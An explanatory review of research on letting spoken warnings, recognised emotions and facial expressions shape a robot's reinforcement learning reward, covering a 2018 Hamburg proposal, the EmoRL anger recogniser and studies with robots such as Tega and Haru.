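# Using human warnings and recognised emotions to shape a robot's reinforcement learning reward

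## A robot's reward, and the proposal to change it with human warnings

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In most robots, an engineer fixes the rule for the reward before training begins, and the people who later live or work beside the robot have no say in it. One line of research tries to give them a say by letting a spoken "bad", a button press, a frown or a shout change the reward while the robot is at work. In 2018, four researchers at the University of Hamburg proposed a version of this for safety. Their robot would listen for warnings, estimate the speaker's emotional state from outward signs such as the voice, and use both to correct its behaviour.

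A household robot is carrying laundry towards the top of a staircase, and its sensors have missed the drop. A person in the room shouts "stop!". The shout can halt the robot now, as an emergency button would. It can also change what the robot does next week, when it carries laundry again with nobody in the room. A robot can have either ability without the other. If the shout only halts it, the robot will head for the same staircase on its next trip, because nothing in its program has changed, whereas a robot that only learns from the shout may fall down the stairs before the lesson takes effect.

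Stopping a robot can also provide training data. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the robot is watched by a person whose only feedback is to end the run when it becomes unsafe. From those stops, a program learns an alarm that flags a chosen share of the robot's future errors and switches the robot into a backup mode. The Hamburg group instead wanted the human's warning to change the robot's reward.

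### How reward becomes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field by Najar and Chetouani (2020), sets out the standard basic terms. A state describes the robot's situation at one moment, including where it is, what it holds and what is in front of it. An action is something the robot can do next. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The task reward is the reward the designer wrote, before any human signal is added. For the laundry robot, it might be 10 points for a delivered basket and nothing otherwise.

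The robot aims to accumulate reward over time, so an action that earns nothing now can still be good if it leads to reward later. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1, called γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

Putting these together gives the value of an action, written Q(s, a): the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. Nobody gives the robot these values. It has to estimate them from experience, and one of the simplest procedures for doing so, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

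Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed and s′ the resulting state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value among all the actions a′ available in s′. So r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the value of action a, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the robot corrects at once, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old value. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one in case a different action is better.

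In an invented example, a robot at the top of the stairs gives "forward" a value of 5 and "turn left", the long way round, a value of 3. It rolls forward and receives a reward of 0, and the best next action has a value of 6. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the fresh estimate is 5.4, and the value of "forward" rises from 5 to 5.2. If a shout adds −10 to the reward for that step, the fresh estimate drops to −4.6 and the value of "forward" falls from 5 to 0.2, so the robot turns left next time. With a smaller α of 0.1, one shout would only lower the value to 4.04, still above 3, and the person would have to shout on three separate trips before the robot turned left.

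The correction also affects earlier actions. The best action at the top of the stairs is now worth 3 instead of 5, so any action that leads there loses value at its next update. Najar and Chetouani note more generally that a person's judgement, once it enters as reward, has effects beyond the last action. This is much of the approach's appeal, but it is also a reason for care, since the effects of a misheard shout would spread in the same way.

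Adding extra reward to the task reward to guide learning is called reward shaping, and the definition fits on one line:

R′ = R + F

The robot learns from R′, the sum of the task reward R and an added term F. Q-learning can use R′, and so can algorithms that adjust the policy directly without estimating values. F can come from a person, but engineers often compute it from the robot's progress instead. One form of F, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

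*EmoBipedNav* (2025) includes emotion in the navigation reward for a two-legged robot that walks among people. The reward is the sum of three terms. The first subtracts 0.6 for a collision and 0.1 for coming too close to a fixed obstacle, the second rewards progress towards the goal, and the third is an emotion-related penalty. The first two make up R, and the third is F. The robot's designers chose this penalty beforehand, so nobody has to warn the robot, whereas in the Hamburg idea F would appear because someone had given a warning.

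Developers also train chatbots on human approval, which *Artificial Emotion* (2025) describes as a standard approach in that field. In the familiar form of this training, a rater is asked to compare finished answers and has time to think. A warning to a robot, however, comes unprompted from whoever is nearby, during an action that may cause harm within seconds, and it rarely includes what the robot should have done instead.

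There is some evidence that it matters whether people give feedback without being asked. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) ran a virtual-reality experiment on how a mobile robot moves around people, comparing feedback prompted by the system with feedback that participants initiated. The self-initiated feedback better captured how safe participants felt. This result concerns the quality of the feedback, and a robot would still have to learn something useful from it.

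### The Hamburg proposal

The proposal grew out of SECURE, an EU project that trained twelve young researchers in robot safety. One of them, Mohammad Ali Zamani, worked at Hamburg under Stefan Wermter from 2016 to 2019. The abstract of an early talk, *Seminar Talk*, already outlines the argument that because people naturally warn each other in words, a robot should understand spoken warnings, with tone of voice and vision as further clues to the threat. The abstract leaves open whether the robot would learn safer actions by reinforcement learning or pick one from a ready-made set.

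By September 2018 the plan was more definite. In *Progress Report*, a three-page paper for a doctoral conference in Madrid, Zamani, Magg and colleagues start by observing that a robot may miss an outside threat, or a mistake in its own plan, that a person in the room can see. Experts also cannot program a robot for every home in advance, so a person's guidance and warnings should help form the signal from which the robot updates its policy. The paper divides the work into three parts, which were at very different stages of completion.

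The first part turns a spoken instruction into a sequence of actions. Given "boil water", for example, it produces steps such as moving to the kettle and grasping it. To detect what the person wants, the group trained a small neural network on an existing collection of household instructions, and it picked the right one of ten classes 89.57% of the time. A Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the action values Q, then generated the steps. It received the state as a list of simple facts, for instance that the kettle is on the sink. *Language-modulated Actions for Safer Human-Robot Interaction using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter version of the paper by Zamani, Magg and colleagues from earlier in 2018, reports that this format cut learning time by about a factor of four. All of this ran in simulation, where the program could read the state directly, whereas a real robot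 would have to work it out from its cameras.

The third part concerns a safe workspace. The group had run a preliminary experiment on this, in which Zamani, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues told a robot arm to keep out of the area where a person was solving a puzzle.

The second part, which matters most here, is headed "Extracting Reward from the Human Speech". The group had built a recogniser that labels speech as angry or neutral and tries to decide early. In a sister project, *Prosodic feature recognition for threat detection*, Lakomkin looked for signs of danger in intonation and loudness. Despite the section's heading, the recogniser outputs only a label, and the paper gives no way to turn "angry" into a reward value for the robot. The group did train the recogniser by reinforcement learning, but that reward was for classifying speech accurately and quickly. The robot's own reward, for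 where it drives and what it grasps, did not change.

Zamani and colleagues connect emotion recognition to learning only in a single sentence on future work. They write that emotion recognition will serve "to filter warnings" and to record the experience in the learner's memory, for updating the policy. They add that the robot would start from a model trained in simulation, so that it could concentrate on new safety cases in the real world. Their conclusion separates two effects of a warning. Rapid anger detection can act as an implicit interruption to the robot's planning, and they already had a component for this. They leave for later the question of how the robot can learn "to immediately avoid the same behavior".

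"Filter" could mean that an utterance counts as a warning only if the speaker sounds angry, or that anger helps to sort urgent warnings from mild ones. Zamani and colleagues do not say which they mean. Under the first reading, the robot would learn nothing from a calm "careful, the stairs". A frightened "stop!" is hard to handle under either reading, because the recogniser has only two labels and neither is fear.

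If the learner is a Deep Q-Network, "memory" means a store of past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. The program repeatedly draws on this store for its updates, so a warning stored with a negative reward would affect many updates, although the person shouted only once. This is very useful for a rare and dangerous event, but a false alarm would be replayed in the same way. The paper does not give the size of the penalty or a rule for choosing which stored step should receive it.

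### What became of it

Judging by its publication lists and project reports, the group has not published any work since then that carries out the plan. Both 2018 papers contain the same "future work" sentence. Zamani's project page, *Language-modulated safer actions*, lists publications up to September 2019, the last of which is about a robot arm learning to reach for objects. CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, published a report on SECURE's final two years, *Safety Enables Cooperation in Uncertain Robotic Environments*. The report credits emotional cues with helping a robot to recognise unsafe situations, but it covers only this recognition step and does not mention the robot's reward changing as a result. None of the project papers listed on CORDIS has a title that indicates such an experiment, but titles are weak evidence, and there may be an unpublished trial.

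The group's closest work to reward shaping is a journal paper from November 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Compositional Representations for Performing Instructions*. In it, Zamani, Magg and colleagues gave their learner intermediate rewards on the way to the goal, which significantly improved its performance. These rewards correspond to F in R′ = R + F, but the team derived them from the symbolic description of the task, with no person involved.

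Wermter did return to spoken interruptions, in a project on robots that misunderstand instructions, which he led with Manfred Eppe of the Hamburg University of Technology from 2020 to 2024. Eppe and Wermter's *Learning Conversational Action Repair for Intelligent Robots* gives the example of a robot that reaches for cleaning detergent when someone has asked for water, and the person interrupts with "stop! No, not the detergent!" This is very close to the staircase example, but the experiment behind it, in Röder and Eppe (2022), *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, handles the interruption differently. It took place in simulation, with a program as the instructor. When the robot touched the wrong object, the program added a correction to the original instruction, so that "grasp the cube" continued with "actually, the green". The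 reward was 0 when the robot met the condition for success and −1 at every other step. The correction specified what the robot should aim for but never added a penalty for what it had just done, and the experiment didn't use tone of voice. The robot learned to follow corrections, though pushing tasks with three objects took millions of simulated steps. Röder's doctoral thesis (2026), *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, continues this language-based research.

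The full combination remains a proposal, so the case for it has to come from experiments on its parts. The signal has to pass through four steps between the person's shout and the robot's next trip past the staircase.

1. Recognise. A program must tell a warning from other speech, including a "stop!" aimed at the dog or the television, and perhaps estimate how alarmed the speaker is.
2. Attribute. The shout arrives late, after the person has seen the danger and reacted, and by then the robot may have taken several more actions. Something has to decide which of them the warning was about.
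3. Convert. The warning must become a number. Coroiu and colleagues, who reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback, found that this step is unavoidable whatever form the feedback takes. They also point out that heavy processing beforehand makes it harder to trace what shaped the final score.
4. Learn. The altered reward must change the policy in the right way, so that the robot avoids this staircase, and preferably other staircases, and still delivers the laundry.

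## Recognising a warning from its words and tone of voice

The laundry robot first has to distinguish warnings from everything else people say near it. It could use the words, the tone of voice or both. The words are a sensible place to start, because a transcript of "don't go near the stairs" contains most of what the robot needs.

### Sorting sentences into advice and warnings

*Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) used sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive or negative, to separate warnings from advice. The researchers asked five people to explain how to play Mario Bros., a video game in which a character runs to the right, collects coins and has to avoid enemies and chasms. Such explanations mix advice, such as "jump on enemies", with warnings, such as "do not fall into chasms". The sentiment analysis software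 was trained on film reviews. The program treated sentences labelled negative as warnings and all others as advice.

At first this worked badly. When people explained the game in their own words, only 47% of the sentences labelled negative were warnings, and the others were advice. Krening and colleagues call these errors false negatives because the negative label was false, but for a robot listening for warnings they would be false alarms. They arise because people mention a danger when they explain how to deal with it. "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" is advice, but mentioning holes was enough to get it labelled negative. The same problem arises in a home, where "The pan is hot, so use the handle" mentions a hazard but is an instruction.

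To fix this, the program split each negative sentence into clauses and labelled each clause separately. If at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral, it counted the whole sentence as advice. In the example, "there are holes in the ground" is negative and "you should jump over" is neutral, so the sentence counts as advice. Accuracy on the free explanations rose from 56% to 83%. The researchers had also asked each person to recommend one action per object, and accuracy on those answers rose from 50% to 86%.

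The second figure is less impressive than it looks because only 4 of those 44 sentences were warnings. A program that labelled every sentence as advice would have scored 91% without finding a single warning. The repair can also miss a real warning. "You're doing well, but you're about to fall" has one positive clause and one negative clause, so the half-or-more rule would count it as advice. For safety, mistaking a warning for advice is worse than the reverse. If "do not walk right into an enemy" passes as advice, the agent will walk right into enemies until it learns from experience not to. Krening and colleagues do not consider this disastrous because the agent can learn from its early mistakes, but unlike Mario, a robot that falls on a staircase may not get another try.

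The program used advice and warnings to steer the agent's choice of action, without changing the reward. The game agent learned by Q-learning, with separate values for each kind of object. The program added a temporary marker to these values, +2000 for each advised action and −2000 for each action in a warning, which was far larger than anything the agent could earn in the game. Suppose a coin and an enemy are in view. The person has advised moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and has warned against moving left for coins and moving right for enemies. The markers total +2000 for jumping right, 0 for moving right and −2000 for moving left, so the agent jumps right.

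The markers never entered the Q-learning update, and the program removed them after the agent had followed the advice a set number of times. In R′ = R + F, F was therefore zero throughout. The markers also did not show how bad an action was, since missing a coin and walking into an enemy both counted as −2000. The agent learned the difference from the game's own reward. In this example, moving right eventually had a value of −40 and moving left only −1.

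Adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the reward that the agent collected, though the plotted result covers only coins and one participant's instructions. The experiment tested the sentence filter and the learning separately. The agents learned from a survey in which participants picked an action for each object from a list, so they received no mislabelled sentences. The gain therefore does not show that the filter works well enough for learning.

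Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, yet none of the five participants gave advice about them in the free explanations. People may not think of a danger until they see the robot heading for it, which is another reason for a robot to listen while it works.

Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, applied the filter to live speech. Twenty-four people, none of them machine-learning experts, each trained a game agent by praising and criticising it aloud. Speech-recognition software turned their words into text, and the sentiment tool classified remarks such as "that is a bad idea" as positive or negative. Speech can therefore be transcribed and labelled while an agent is acting. However, Krening and Feigh do not report the filter's accuracy, and the feedback again guided the choice of action rather than the reward.

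### What the speaker objects to

A robot that correctly identifies a warning still needs to know what the warning is about. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) splits each remark into a sentiment score and the features that the remark refers to. A feature is any property of a situation that might matter to the speaker, such as a colour or a room. How the program finds the features depends on the remark. "Good job" refers to what the robot has just done, so the program takes the features of the robot's last actions. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to something the robot could have done, so the program takes the features of that alternative. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names its feature, the kitchen, directly.

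The program then assumes that

sentiment ≈ f · w

Here f records which features the remark refers to, and w holds a weight for each feature, representing how much the speaker likes or dislikes it. The program estimates w, starting with every weight at zero and a wide margin of uncertainty. After each remark, it adjusts the weights to better explain the sentiment. "I think yellow is bad" scores −16 and refers only to yellow, so the weight for yellow moves down towards −16. Praise for a series of actions spreads over all the features involved, so the program needs several such remarks to work out which ones the speaker liked. The resulting weights define a reward, so people's words change what the learner tries to collect, unlike in the Mario experiment.

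Sumers and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. A learner steered a robot on the screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, but only a second player, the teacher, could see the values. After each eight-second round, the teacher typed feedback. In the first experiment, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each. Teachers judged what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds, described what was good or bad in 34%, and said what the learner should have done instead in only 6%.

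In the second experiment, 148 new teachers each taught one of three programs. Averaged over ten rounds, a program that interpreted the words literally reached 34.7% of the highest possible score. A version with two added assumptions about how people talk reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own score. A neural network trained on the earlier games to predict the weights directly reached 35.0%.

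Two of these programs would have trouble with warnings. The neural network mishandled remarks that call a feature bad, probably because teachers rarely phrased their feedback this way, so it had few examples to learn from. "The stairs are dangerous" has this form. The most successful program treats a feature mentioned without any sentiment as a recommendation, because teachers often typed just "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good. If someone shouted "the stairs!", it would raise the value of stairs, because only the voice distinguishes this warning from a recommendation.

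### Detecting anger before the speaker finishes

Emotion changes the voice physically, for example by altering the position of the larynx and the tension of the vocal folds. Spezialetti, Placidi and Rossi (2020), in *Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that recognisers measure the resulting changes in pitch, loudness and other qualities of the sound, usually without using the meaning of the words. They reviewed 17 studies of emotion recognition in human-robot interaction, only one of which relied on the voice alone. That study covered five speakers and six emotions, and reached 80.73% accuracy.

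EmoRL, the Hamburg group's recogniser, labels speech as angry or neutral. Lakomkin, Zamani and colleagues (2018) wanted it to detect anger before the end of an utterance, because the time gained might matter for safety.

Every 10 milliseconds, the program takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound and measures its pitch, its loudness and the probability that it contains a voice. It also computes 15 coefficients that summarise how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, and tracks how they change. A single slice is too short to reveal an emotion, so the measurements go into a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory with each new slice. The program averages the memory states so far and uses the result to compute the probability that the speaker is angry. It assigns the label "angry" if this probability is above 0.5 and "neutral" otherwise.

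An ordinary recogniser would do this once, when the utterance is over. EmoRL has a further component that chooses repeatedly between "wait" and "terminate" while the person speaks. If it waits, the program takes in more sound. If it terminates, the program stops listening and issues its label. The researchers trained this component by reinforcement learning, with a reward that arrives only at the end:

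r = ±1 + 1/(t + 1)

The first term is +1 for a correct label and −1 if the label is wrong or the utterance ends without a decision. In the second term, t is the time step at which the component terminates. This term is a bonus that is larger for earlier decisions, falling from 1 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 1 and 0.01 at t = 99.

Taken literally, this formula can reward an immediate guess more than a correct recognition made later. In the group's data, the more common label is correct 67% of the time, so a component that always guessed it at t = 0 would receive an average of 0.34 from the first term and 1 from the second. This total of 1.34 is more than even a perfect recogniser could receive from the third step onwards. The trained component did not do this, but the example shows that a reward can easily favour behaviour its designers did not want.

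The paper's table of rewards also swaps the terms "false positive" and "false negative". It lists angry speech labelled neutral as a false positive, and neutral speech labelled angry as a false negative. This made no difference to training, because both errors received a reward of −1. For a robot near a staircase, though, a missed shout is worse than a false alarm, and a designer could give it a larger penalty.

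The group used recordings of ten actors in scripted and improvised scenes. They kept 3,395 angry or neutral utterances on which at least two annotators agreed, and replayed them through loudspeakers 1.6 metres from the head of an iCub, a humanoid robot. Projectors, computers and the head itself made background noise. In each test, the program labelled the speech of an actor whose voice was not in its training data. The group compared the program with a similar network that has no waiting component and always uses a fixed share of the utterance.

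| Recogniser | Share of utterance used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | none | 67% | 0.50 |
| Fixed share | 50% | 81.4% | 0.77 |
| Fixed share | 75% | 82.0% | 0.81 |
| EmoRL | 57% on average | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| Whole utterance | 100% | 82.8% | 0.87 |

AUC is the probability that the recogniser gives a higher anger score to a randomly chosen angry utterance than to a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. EmoRL nearly matched the recogniser that used the whole utterance in both accuracy and AUC. Its AUC was noticeably higher than that of a recogniser that used only the first half of each utterance. Its accuracy was barely higher, and the accuracy figures vary by about five percentage points.

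Utterances in the collection last about six seconds on average, so 57% of one is around three and a half seconds. A shouted "stop!" is much shorter, so the experiment gives little idea of how quickly or how well EmoRL would label it.

### What noise does to the signal

EmoRL coped well with the laboratory noise, with an accuracy of 84.9% on the clean recordings and 82.5% on those from the iCub's microphones. A companion study by the same group, *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction* (Lakomkin, Zamani and colleagues, 2018), found much larger losses. The group trained networks on clean recordings from the same collection to separate angry, happy, neutral and sad speech, then tested them on the robot's recordings. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 for each emotion combines the share of that emotion's utterances that the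 network finds with the share of the network's labels for that emotion that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

The recurrent network's score fell from 0.531 on clean recordings to 0.144 on the robot's. The researchers then varied the tempo and loudness of the training recordings and mixed in household noise and room echoes. With this training, the network scored 0.411 on the robot's recordings and did no worse on the clean ones. The household noise mattered most. Without it, the score on the robot's recordings was about 37% lower.

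EmoRL's task was easier because it had two labels instead of four. Its training data also appears to have included the robot's own recordings, which would explain part of the difference. Most homes will not resemble the laboratory, so the larger loss probably better indicates what happens when a robot moves to an unfamiliar room. The household noise in the second study excluded any sample tagged as speech, a scream or a shout, so the networks were trained on few examples of a second raised voice in the background.

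The group also trained networks to estimate arousal (how excited the speaker is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is). Without noise in its training, the recurrent network overestimated arousal on the robot's recordings, possibly because it treated slices of pure noise as excited speech. A robot using it could then mistake a loud fan for an alarmed person. The correlation between the network's estimates and human ratings fell further for valence, from 0.525 to 0.076, than for arousal, from 0.715 to 0.572. Training with noise raised the valence correlation only to 0.33. Lakomkin and colleagues note that valence is hard to judge without the words. A robot across the room may therefore detect that someone is worked up but not whether they are cheering or screaming.

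### How many alarms would be real

A recogniser that is right 82.5% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms, because people rarely shout at their robots. Suppose that 1 utterance in 100 is angry and that EmoRL is right 82.5% of the time on both angry and neutral speech, although the published figure covers the two together. Out of 10,000 utterances, it would correctly flag about 83 of the 100 angry ones and wrongly flag about 1,733 of the 9,900 neutral ones. Only about 4.5% of the alarms would be real. If one utterance in three were angry, which is closer to the mix in EmoRL's recordings, about 70% of the alarms would be real.

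False alarms do more harm when the robot learns from them than when it only stops. A needless stop wastes a few seconds. But if every alarm added a penalty to the reward, about 21 of every 22 penalties would be for actions that nobody had complained about. For half of the alarms to be real, the recogniser could flag no more than about 1 neutral utterance in 120. A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for "angry" above 0.5, but the recogniser will then miss more real shouts.

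Checking the words as well as the tone could reduce false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every angry utterance is a warning, and that a word filter accepts 90% of these and wrongly accepts 5% of all other utterances. If the robot reacts only when the words and the tone both indicate a warning, and the two recognisers' errors are unrelated, about 46% of its alarms are real. That is ten times the share from the voice alone, but the robot misses about a quarter of the angry warnings. Assuming unrelated errors is optimistic, because someone talking about a danger may well sound tense without warning anyone. Still, this double check may be the most useful way to interpret the Hamburg plan to filter warnings by emotion.

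### Anger and warnings come apart

Many angry utterances are not warnings to the robot. Someone may shout at the football on television, at a child or at a caller on the phone while the robot is doing nothing wrong. If the robot treated the shouting as feedback, it would lower the value of whatever it was doing at the time.

Many good warnings are not angry. An anger recogniser would miss a calm "careful, the stairs", which is the most useful kind of warning because the robot still has time to change course. A person who notices the danger late is more likely to be frightened than angry. Lakomkin and colleagues chose anger for its urgency and left out recordings that annotators had labelled as fear or frustration, so their experiment cannot show which label a frightened "stop!" would get.

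A recogniser that estimates arousal and valence, instead of naming an emotion, might avoid part of the problem. Different emotions can have similar values on these scales, which Spezialetti and colleagues mention as a drawback, but for warnings this could be an advantage. Fear and anger both have high arousal and negative valence, and the robot does not need to tell them apart. However, the approach depends on valence estimates, which the noise around the iCub degraded most, and it would not help with the calm warning or the shout at the television.

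### Natural speech in 2025

EmoRL's actors expressed emotions on purpose, and everyday speech is harder to label. A good yardstick is a 2025 competition at Interspeech, a conference on speech technology. Its organisers wanted to move the field from controlled recordings to spontaneous speech (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). According to Interspeech, the material came from a collection of more than 324 hours of natural podcast conversation. At least five people labelled each clip, and if they could not settle on one emotion, the clip did not count in the test (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025).

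Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) finished among the top three teams in an emotion recognition competition with the system described in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*. The system had to choose among eight emotions and reached a macro-F1 just above 0.41. The test had equal numbers of each emotion, so random guessing would score about 0.125. The winner of a similar competition a year earlier had reached only about 0.35. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) describes that competition's test as balanced too. Recognisers are improving, but the leading ones still mislabel a large share of natural speech. The 0.41 score is not directly comparable with EmoRL's 82.5%, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among eight.

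Recognising emotion in speech is difficult partly because people disagree about it. The annotators did not agree on any emotion for about 19% of the training clips. The organisers could drop such clips from the test, but a robot at home has to decide how to treat every utterance. Fear, which is important for warnings, was also scarce. Only 1,120 of the roughly 84,000 training clips were labelled as fear, compared with 29,243 labelled as neutral. Feng and colleagues add that emotional expression can differ considerably between groups of speakers, which their system did not account for.

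Two of their design choices would suit a robot that learns from warnings. First, they combined the voice with a transcript, which raised one version's score from 0.383 to 0.402 on the development data. The gain is small, but the task was to name an emotion, and words probably matter more for spotting a warning. Second, they trained the system to predict how the annotators' votes would divide among the emotions, instead of predicting a single emotion. A result of 50% fear and 40% anger leaves the exact emotion uncertain, but it would be strong evidence of alarm for the robot.

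Other entrants used large language models that take sound as input as well as text. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned speech models of this kind and added text models to interpret the context of the words. This approach is attractive for warnings because one model could use the words, tone and situation together. A developer could ask it directly whether a remark was a warning to the robot, without using an emotion label. The competition scored only emotion labels on podcast clips, so its results don't measure how well such a model would distinguish a "stop!" meant for the robot from one meant for a dog.

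## Using facial expressions, engagement and brain signals as reward

A person who sees the laundry robot roll towards the stairs may stare, frown or tense up before saying anything. A camera can pick up a frown even in a room too noisy for a voice recogniser. A designer can put the recognised emotion into the state s, as a fact about the person that the robot takes into account, or into the reward r, as something the robot tries to bring about.

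Suppose the camera labels people as tense or relaxed. If the label is part of the state, the robot keeps separate values Q(s, a) for driving past a tense person and past a relaxed one, and it may learn to slow down for the tense one. Its reward doesn't depend on whether the person then relaxes. If the label is part of the reward, say +1 for a relaxed face, the robot is rewarded for anything that relaxes people, including tricks that leave its driving as dangerous as before. The Hamburg proposal needs emotion to affect the reward, because a warning is supposed to make the robot avoid what it just did.

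### Emotion as part of the state

In *Autonomous Storytelling for Social Robot with Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had listeners teach Haru, a small tabletop robot with animated eyes, how to tell them stories. Haru used its camera to classify the listener's face as happy, sad, neutral or surprised, and treated the result as its current state. In each state, it could choose among 24 ways to tell a story, which combined slow or fast speech, a low or high tone, a smile or no movement, and a comedy, a sad story or science fiction. The listener then approved, for a reward of +1, or disapproved, for −1, and Haru updated its values by Q-learning. Haru used the listener's expression only to select which set of values to use, and its reward came only from the explicit feedback.

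Twenty students each taught Haru live for up to 100 rounds, though they acted out the four emotions on request. They mostly disapproved at first but almost always approved by the end. They tended to train Haru to tell sad stories in the sad state, which Zhang and colleagues found a little surprising, since people usually try to cheer up a sad friend. A robot rewarded for smiles might well have settled on comedies, so whether emotion is used as the state or the reward can change what the robot learns to do.

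The students also listened to a human storyteller and to a "neutral" Haru, which could learn which type of story to tell but kept its voice and movements fixed. On a five-point scale, they rated the full version's performance 1.31 points above the neutral one's and not significantly below the human's. These ratings are weak evidence about learning, because the full version had a more expressive delivery and the experiment had no expressive Haru that did not learn.

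Belo, Azevedo and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals*, also included emotion in the state. Their simulated robot learned when to wait, look at a person, wave or offer a handshake. It received eight greyscale images and a label marking the person's face as positive, negative, neutral or not visible. The reward was 1 for a returned handshake, −0.2 for a refused one and −0.1 for an ignored wave, with a further penalty of 1 if the episode ran out of time without a handshake. A successful wave earned 0, because a robot rewarded for waving might have kept waving at the same person. The robot learned to wait or look when the face was negative, and to wave or offer its hand when it was positive.

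This robot learned only from a simulated human, which followed scripts and probability tables. For example, when the robot waved, a happy person had a 90% chance of moving or looking at it. The robot therefore learned the programmers' assumptions about moods. Afterwards, 13 people watched 100 short scenes from the simulation and judged the robot's choice in each.

Belo and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 72.5% for a version that received only the images, without the emotion label. But a robot that chose at random scored 62%, because the measure averages over the four actions and gives credit for every action the robot rightly did not take. By their figures for each action, the robot took the action the judges preferred in 79 of the 100 scenes, compared with 45 for the image-only version and 24 for random choice. The label was clearly useful, but it also showed whether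 a face was visible, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with emotion.

### Emotion as reward

Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear, tried to improve the mood of the children it was tutoring. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, placed it in a preschool, where it helped children to learn Spanish words with a game on a tablet. Software on a phone estimated each child's valence, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100, from the face. The reward was a weighted sum:

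r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

Dividing by two puts valence on the same 0 to 100 scale as engagement. Tega also had coarse versions of both signals in its state, along with whether the child was using the tablet and whether the last answer was right. It chose among seven responses, including an excited "woo hoo", a frustrated remark, a yawn and no response. It learned with SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that updates using the value of the next action the robot actually takes instead of the best one available.

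This two-month experiment is one of the few in which real people reacted live to a robot that was learning from their faces. Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children aged three to five but analysed data from only 18, because seven completed too few sessions and nine were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions. Nine of the 18 had a robot that learned, and the other nine had one that kept its starting policy, which largely mirrored the child's mood.

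Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by an average of 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in either session alone, so the finding depends entirely on the change between the two. Tega's values were still changing after seven sessions, and it chose at least a quarter of its responses at random throughout, so some of the benefit may have come from variety.

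Engagement made up 60% of the reward, but Tega had little influence over it. When Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each gesture, the only significant change was a drop in engagement after the yawn. Tega also never interacted with a child who stayed in a negative mood, so it could not learn how to respond to one. A household robot would have the same trouble learning to respond to fear, which it might see only a few times a year.

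The formula suits a tutor but would be dangerous for the laundry robot on a staircase. A panicking person with a valence of −100 and an engagement of 100 would give the robot a reward of 60, while a calm, half-attentive person with a valence of 0 and an engagement of 50 would give it 50. The robot would therefore get a higher reward for terrifying people than for leaving them calm. When valence is negative, a safety reward has to treat engagement as a sign of alarm instead of adding it to the reward.

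*A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) reports a later study in which Tega again adapted to real children. Children with a personalised robot were more engaged and learned more target words than the other children. According to Zhang and colleagues, the robot's reward combined engagement with the child's progress in vocabulary and grammar. Including progress protects against a robot that merely entertains. A safety robot would likewise need some measure of actual danger as well as people's facial expressions.

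Another option is to reward a change in emotion instead of its level. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier chess companion for children whose reward was the difference in the child's valence before and after each of its supportive responses. Forty children took part in a preliminary study. Using the difference cancels out the child's general mood, which would otherwise make a cheerful child reward whatever the robot does and a gloomy one reward hardly anything. This would help a robot in a home where somebody is already in a bad temper, though the person's mood may still change for reasons unrelated to the robot.

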